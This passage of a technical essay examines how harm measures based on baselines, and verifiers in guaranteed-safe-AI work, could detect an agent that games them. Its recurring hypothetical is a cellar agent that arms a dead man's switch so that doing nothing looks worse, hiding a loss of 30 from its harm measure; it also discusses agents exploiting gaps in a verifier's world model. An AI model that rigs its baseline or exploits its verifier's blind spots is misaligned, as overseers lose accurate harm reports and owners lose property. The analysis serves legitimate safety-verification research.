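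Nobody appears to have published a proof that every baseline must be either steerable or out of date, but a narrower limit applies to measures that depend only on the current state and the next action. Suppose a vase is moving along a belt towards the edge, either because the agent put it there by mistake or because the vase's owner is throwing it away. Such a measure must give taking the vase off the same score in both cases, so it either gives the agent a reason to interfere with the owner or gives it no reason to correct its own mistake. To separate the two cases, the measure needs a record of who put the vase on the belt.

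### Who chooses the default

With the inaction baselines, designers have to make the fewest judgements about the default, provided that "doing nothing" has a clear meaning. But they still have to write a reward that covers the finished task and, for the restarted version, decide which events should reset the baseline.

A safe default policy takes more work. Vaskov and colleagues wrote theirs by hand and suggest that designers could also calculate one from a model of the vehicle or train one to imitate people. A policy trained that way would copy people's bad habits too. For the future-task reward, designers must also choose the probabilities of future tasks. Krakovna and colleagues gave every goal state the same probability, which makes a trivial rearrangement of the room as important as an unbroken vase.

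The default utility has to be judged for each person and situation, and Beckers and colleagues give no general method for doing so. They note that a waiter who gets no tip has a better claim to have been harmed in the United States than in parts of Europe, where people may not expect one. They regard such disagreements as a reason to state the threshold openly.

Richens and colleagues considered avoiding the choice of a default action by taking the largest harm over every possible default, but found that this gave undesirable results in their examples. Under that rule, anyone who could have given Bob a set of golf clubs and didn't would have harmed him. The no-agent value avoids most of the judgement involved in choosing a default, since its default is that nobody deploys the agent. But it requires a full account of what people value, which side-effect penalties were meant to make unnecessary.

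## What a verifier could detect

A verifier's proof that an agent's measured harm stays below a limit can hold even when the agent is gaming the measure. With a stepwise baseline, nine-step inaction rollouts and a measure that counts only losses, the cellar agent's measured harm is 0 at every step. A verifier with a perfect model of the cellar could correctly prove this, and the owner would still lose goods worth 30.

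Such a check can even favour gaming. If developers train many agents, discard those that fail and keep the one that earns the most, they may select one that passes by gaming the measure. To detect this, a verifier must also check a property that baseline gaming violates.

### Harm limits in guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a family of approaches with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world. A *specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is right. The paper allows specifications about what would have happened otherwise, and it warns of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people want once someone optimises it. Its appendix defines harm relative to a default utility.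 If that default is set at 100, the shortcut in the cellar counts as harm.

The British research agency ARIA funds a programme to build tools for this kind of verification. As Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis from May 2026, a specification might limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. At least two different limits fit that description:

- The agent may raise the overall probability of the outcome by no more than some amount. Treatment 2 from the earlier example passes easily, because it cuts the death rate from 50% to 20%.
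- The agent may cause the outcome, where it would not otherwise have happened, with no more than some probability. Treatment 2 fails if that limit is 5%, because it kills 10% of patients who would have lived.

The designers must also say when the period of doing nothing begins. If it begins at the start, the damage in the cellar can count under either limit, but if it begins at the agent's latest action, the agent can hide the damage.

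*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses both starting points. Its system answers questions with probabilities. For each answer, a guardrail estimates the log-odds of a specified harmful event, ln(p/(1 − p)), with and without the release, and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by a threshold α or more. A separate requirement compares the whole deployment with a system that never answers, which amounts to an initial inaction baseline.

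The separate requirement is necessary because small increases can add up. Suppose the harmful event has a probability of 0.1% if the system stays silent, and each of 50 answers adds 0.1 to the log-odds. Every answer passes when α is 0.11, but the probability rises to about 13% if the increases add up. Bengio and colleagues say designers must either check that the whole deployment stays within its limit or assume it does, and they suggest dividing a fixed risk budget among the answers.

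The check on each answer has the same weakness that the dead man's switch exploited. It is based on withholding one answer while the system's rule for all the others stays the same, much like a single pause after which the agent resumes its policy. If withholding that answer would cause a disaster, releasing a harmful one looks safe by comparison. Bengio and colleagues state that their method assumes withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and that settings where it isn't need a separate analysis or a safer default.

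*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an earlier version of the guardrail, which can block an action when the estimated probability that it leads to harm passes a threshold. A limit on the plain probability of a bad outcome has no baseline for an agent to worsen. But in the hospital example, 20% of patients die on either treatment and 50% die untreated, so a 10% limit on the probability of death would block both treatments and leave patients with the 50% risk.

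### Checking two courses of events at once

Suppose a vase lies broken at the end of a conveyor belt. Relative to the baseline, the agent did harm if the vase would otherwise have stayed whole, but not if it would have broken anyway. The actual events can be identical in both cases, so a verifier can't measure baseline harm from those events alone.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2010) gives a general account of requirements that involve more than one run of a system. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable runs, and a system satisfies it if every run it can produce is in the set. "No customer record ever leaves the company" is an ordinary property, since one run is enough to show a violation. A *hyperproperty* is a condition on the whole set of runs a system can produce. One example is the requirement that a program's output not depend on a secret password, since showing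 a violation requires comparing two runs with different passwords. Measuring harm against a baseline likewise requires comparing a run with the agent to a run with the default.

A standard technique turns the comparison back into an ordinary property:

1. Make two copies of the world model, both in the same starting state.
2. Let the agent act in one copy and the default policy in the other.
3. Give both copies the same chance events.
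4. Treat each pair of states as a single state, and check that the gap in value between the two copies never exceeds the limit.

If one copy has n states, two copies have up to n² pairs of states. The room with two cups has four states and therefore 16 pairs. A model built from 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million states and about 1.1 trillion pairs. A checker needs to cover only the pairs that can occur, but their number can still grow quickly.

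This procedure implements the initial inaction baseline when the default is to do nothing. The checker can compute the largest-shortfall measure without making a new copy for every state the agent visits. It runs the two copies as one, then splits them, and considers every possible moment for the split, which takes at most n + n² combined states.

Vaskov and colleagues run a sampled version of this comparison, replaying the default policy from the states in recorded runs. This takes much less work than a proof, but it covers only those runs. If 3,000 independent runs show no violation, a tester can be 95% confident that violations occur in fewer than 0.1% of runs like those. An agent that arms its device only in a rare situation may never do so in the sample.

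When nobody can observe the chance events, several causal models may fit the same data. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) calculates the range of answers those models allow. A cautious verifier could use the worst answer in that range.

### A test for a worsened default

The cellar agent hides its damage by first making inaction worse, so a verifier can look for that step directly. For each action the agent takes, it calculates two values:

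- the value of what follows if the agent does nothing for one step and then behaves by default;
- the value of what follows if the agent takes the action and then behaves by default.

If the second value is lower than the first by more than some threshold, the verifier raises an alarm. The table shows the test applied to the cellar. The default is doing nothing, and every prediction runs past step 20.

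| Step | Action | Goods if the agent pauses, then does nothing | Goods if it acts, then does nothing | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arms the timer | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 15 | Takes the shortcut | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 19 | Resets the timer | 0 | 70 | −70 |

The alarm at step 1 has a value of 100, the same quantity as the penalty from full-length inaction rollouts, but it triggers a review instead of reducing the agent's reward. The agent therefore can't offset it by earning more reward elsewhere. The value overstates the eventual loss, but this matters less for an alarm than for a penalty, because a reviewer can look at what the agent did before deciding how to respond.

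The three drops add up to 30, which is the true loss. The sum matches the true loss whenever the world has no chance events, the default is to do nothing, and all predictions end on the same date. Under those conditions, the value after a pause at one step equals the value after the action at the previous step, so these values cancel when the drops are added. The sum is then the outcome of doing nothing from the start minus the actual outcome, which is the loss measured against the initial inaction baseline.

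The verifier needs both the individual drops and their sum. A gain in one place can cancel a loss in another when the drops are added up, but the drop at step 1 still shows when the agent made the commitment. The sum is needed to detect an agent that worsens the default gradually. At the payroll company, a sudden stop in the first month would delay no payments, but a stop three years later would delay 5,000. If the dependence grows evenly, that number rises by about 139 each month. An alarm set for a rise of 200 in one month would never go off, but a running total would pass 200 in the second month.

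A verifier can run the same test before deployment, using two copies of the world model. It then has to prove that no action the agent could take produces a drop above the threshold. This proof rules out any use of the flood device, including uses that don't hide damage.

### False alarms

Driving onto a motorway also makes inaction dangerous, so the test shows a large drop whenever an agent does it, although this is exactly what its passengers want. The test would also flag a surgeon's first incision, since abandoning the patient at that point could be fatal.

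A better default removes many of these alarms. For a car on a motorway, that default might be to slow down and stop on the hard shoulder. The table compares doing nothing with a competent fallback like this.

| Action | Default: do nothing | Default: competent fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Joining a motorway | Alarm | No alarm |
| Arming a timer that the fallback can reset | Alarm | No alarm |
| Arming a timer that only the agent can reset | Alarm | Alarm |
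| Starting an operation that only the agent can finish | Alarm | Alarm |

If the harm measure uses the same fallback, the missing alarm in the second row does no damage, because the measure still counts the shortcut as a loss of 30.

The last two rows show a limit of the test. Sabotage and surgery both leave people dependent on the agent, and a verifier can't tell them apart by the size of the drop. The verifier could also search for another way to do the task that produces a smaller drop. The cellar agent could have done its job without a timer, while the surgeon may have no such alternative. This search takes a lot of work, and it requires a task description that defines what counts as doing the task equally well.

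An alarm need not stop the agent. The verifier could save the state just before the alarm and use it as the baseline for later comparisons. The car could then join the motorway, but if the agent spilled coffee on the way, the verifier would compare the result with a parked car instead of a crash, so the danger the agent had entered would not excuse the spill.

### Inspecting the whole path

If an agent returns the rescued vase to the belt, the final state matches the baseline, so a verifier needs a different check. It can use the largest-shortfall measure, which covers the owner's prospects along the whole path.

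The test for a worsened default also separates this kind of undoing from repair, though both reverse something the agent did. If the agent returns the vase to the belt, the value under inaction falls from 1 to 0. If the agent closes a door it left open, and so stops the wind from knocking over a vase inside, the value rises from 0 to 1. Removing a two-year-old footbridge would also lower the value if the model includes the family that relies on it.

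A verifier can detect some harmful reversals without comparing the run to a second course of events. For example, an agent that copies a customer table to an outside server breaks the rule that no record may leave the company, even if it later deletes the copy. The verifier can check that rule at every step of a single run. Ammann includes such requirements among the programme's specifications, written in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements such as "this never happens" or "this happens before that".

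These rules are easier to check than a comparison with a baseline, and the agent can't satisfy them by cleaning up after a violation. But somebody has to write each rule, and the verifier's model of the system has to include every place where a violation could happen. If the model includes the database but not the network connection, the verifier may prove that no record ever leaves, even though the agent could send records over that connection.

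### Looking for the incentive

The tests so far examine what an agent does. A verifier can also ask whether the measure gives the agent a reason to influence the baseline. Tom Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, answer such questions with a diagram that has a node for the agent's decision, a node for its utility and nodes for facts about the world. Arrows run from causes to effects.

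An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if influencing that variable is a means to higher utility. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to the utility. We can apply this to baseline gaming by taking the agent's choice at step 1 as the one decision, treating its later behaviour as part of the world, and using the baseline as the variable.

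| Baseline | Does a chain run from the decision through the baseline to the penalty? |
|---|---|
| Starting state | No |
| Initial inaction | No |
| Initial inaction, restarted at each reward | Yes, if the agent affects when it earns rewards |
| Stepwise | Yes, because each comparison starts from the state the agent produced |
| Largest shortfall from any visited state | Yes, but the agent can only raise this baseline |

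When no chain exists, the agent can't lower its penalty by moving the baseline. When one exists, the agent may have an incentive to move the baseline, because the diagram shows what affects what but not the direction or size of the effect. The last row is a false alarm of this kind, because a higher baseline can't lower the penalty.

This check does not detect offsetting or interference, because both work through the actual state of the world, which every useful agent has to influence. The initial inaction baseline passes the check but still gives the agent a reason to put the rescued vase back. The check is also reliable only if the diagram is complete. If an agent can persuade the people who set a default utility to lower it, and the designer has left out the arrow for that influence, the check will miss the incentive.

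### When the model is wrong

All these tests compare the model's predictions, so mistakes in the model can make their results wrong. In a simple estimate by Dalrymple and colleagues, a model that gets each step right with probability 1 − ε gets n steps right with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The flood comes 19 steps after the agent arms the timer, so with ε at 1%, the model has about an 83% chance of predicting every step correctly. If the errors in the two predictions are independent, both are right about 68% of the time. For the payroll company, a model with a 99.9% chance of getting each day right would have about a one-in-three chance of getting three years entirely right.

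This estimate assumes that any error would make verification fail, though many errors will not matter. It also assumes that errors are random, which may be too optimistic when an agent is optimising against the verifier. An agent with a better model of the cellar could choose a device that the verifier's model omits, and every test above would then return zero.

In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that accurate predictions alone don't show that a world model is safe to rely on. A model can fail in how it records observations, remembers past states or evaluates plans, and the resulting mistakes can carry over into later updates. Marklund and colleagues distinguish two sources of uncertainty. A designer may not know how the world works, or may know but lack the time to write it all down. More data helps with the first problem, but it doesn't supply what the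 designer left out of the specification.

A baseline is also hard to check because it describes events that never happen. Ammann's programme proposes monitoring a system during use and checking whether new observations fit the model. This can expose errors about what the agent does, but it can't directly test a prediction about what would have happened if the agent had stopped on the first day. A model may therefore predict ordinary operation very accurately and still be badly wrong about inaction, especially if the agent never pauses.

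The payroll company could test part of the prediction by having people run one month's payments without the agent. If the people fail, the managers learn that the default has worsened. In the cellar, the same test would set off a dead man's switch, so the owner would have to run it in a simulation or on a copy of the system.

If the agent's own model supplies the baseline, the agent benefits from errors that make inaction look worse. Bengio and colleagues propose a separate predictor whose training never rewards it for the consequences of its answers. They prove a limit on the probability that training produces a predictor that adds too much risk when deployed with safeguards. The limit is the product of how common dangerous predictors are among untrained ones with similar accuracy and how far training could concentrate on them. Nobody can calculate either quantity directly in practice.

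The argument that dangerous predictors are rare rests on the claim that causing serious harm would take many coordinated underestimates of risk. This argument applies less well to commitments. If the guardrail misjudges the single action that arms a device, its later estimates can all be accurate and still use a flooded cellar as the baseline for judging the agent. The theorem also excludes harm from honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power, so it doesn't cover a predictor that doesn't know about the timer.

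### Beyond the horizon

A verifier that looks 100 steps ahead can miss a flood set for step 200. It can add a condition on the state at step 100 instead of looking further ahead. Vaskov and colleagues use a *viability kernel*, which for a default policy is the set of states from which the policy would keep within the safety limit indefinitely, whatever chance events occur.

If the verifier requires every prediction to end inside this set, an armed timer fails the test even when the flood would come long after the prediction ends. The goods are still intact at step 100, but they will be lost if the agent does nothing after that. The verifier doesn't have to simulate the remaining 100 steps each time, but someone must first prove which states belong to the set. For a vehicle, this may mean calculating its stopping distance. For an agent that manages a company's finances, nobody may be able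 to describe the set. Ordinary accidents may also leave the set empty unless the designers allow some risk.

### Agents that no general checker can decide

Even with a perfect model and an unlimited horizon, a verifier could not judge every possible agent. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. For any program, someone could build an agent that runs it one instruction at a time while doing harmless work, and arms the flood timer only if the program stops. A verifier that could always tell whether an agent will ever arm the timer could therefore decide whether any given program stops, which is impossible.

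In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi proves that if an attacker can modify an agent in arbitrary ways, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the modified agent will ever violate the safety requirements. He also shows that the problem is decidable over a fixed, finite horizon, where a randomised procedure can certify safety in polynomial time, meaning that the computation grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The developer can then give an outside party a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the certificate is valid without revealing the private details behind it.

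The impossibility result applies to programs with unlimited memory and time, but a checker can in principle work through any finite model, however large. A verifier can also demand a proof from the developer and reject any agent that comes without one, instead of having to reach a verdict on every agent. It will then reject some agents that are safe. Checking a proof is often much easier than finding it, so in Ammann's programme AI systems search for the proofs and a small trusted program checks them.

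### Inferring harm from what an agent does

Sometimes a verifier can watch an agent but can't inspect its program or its model of the world. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* shows how much the verifier can infer from the agent's behaviour about the harm the agent believes its decisions cause. The result assumes that the agent correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where people have observed it, and that outcomes are either good (1) or bad (0).

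Let p be the share of good outcomes after the agent's decision, and p₀ the share after the default. The expected harm, as the agent understands it, must then lie in this range:

max{0, p₀ − p} ≤ harm ≤ min{p₀, 1 − p}

The paper prints this inequality with p in place of 1 − p, which doesn't match its own definition of harm. In the hospital example, p₀ is 0.5 and p is 0.8 for both treatments, so the harm lies between 0 and 0.2. The printed version would put it between 0.3 and 0.5, even though only 20% of treated patients die.

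Within the correct range, a verifier can't use the observed outcomes to distinguish treatment 1, with a harm of 0, from treatment 2, with a harm of 0.1. Richens and colleagues describe how to calculate an upper limit on harm when the causal model is unknown. A cautious verifier could use that limit, but it would then assign both treatments a harm of 0.2.

Manipulating the baseline also distorts the range. Suppose an outcome counts as good if all the goods in the cellar survive. Once the agent has armed its device, doing nothing always ends in a flood, so p₀ is 0 and the harm must be exactly 0. Before step 1, doing nothing always saved the goods and the shortcut always ruined some of them, so observations from that period give a p₀ of 1, a p of 0 and a harm of exactly 1. The verifier therefore has to know which observations date from before the commitment.

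The verifier also needs to have seen the agent follow the default at least some of the time, because an agent that never pauses provides no direct evidence about p₀. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* deals with this by assuming that the observed agent tries every decision occasionally, as it might during training.

Even good observations of an agent may not predict what it will do in a new setting. The paper proves that past conduct cannot rule out any decision if the agent learns that some part of the world now works differently and the verifier knows nothing about how. Some knowledge of the change can narrow the possibilities. For instance, when the change fixes a variable at a known value, observations of cases where it already had that value may show that the agent would regard one decision as worse than another. A developer who tests an agent in a simulated cellar therefore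 has to know how the real cellar differs before using the results to predict what the agent will do there.
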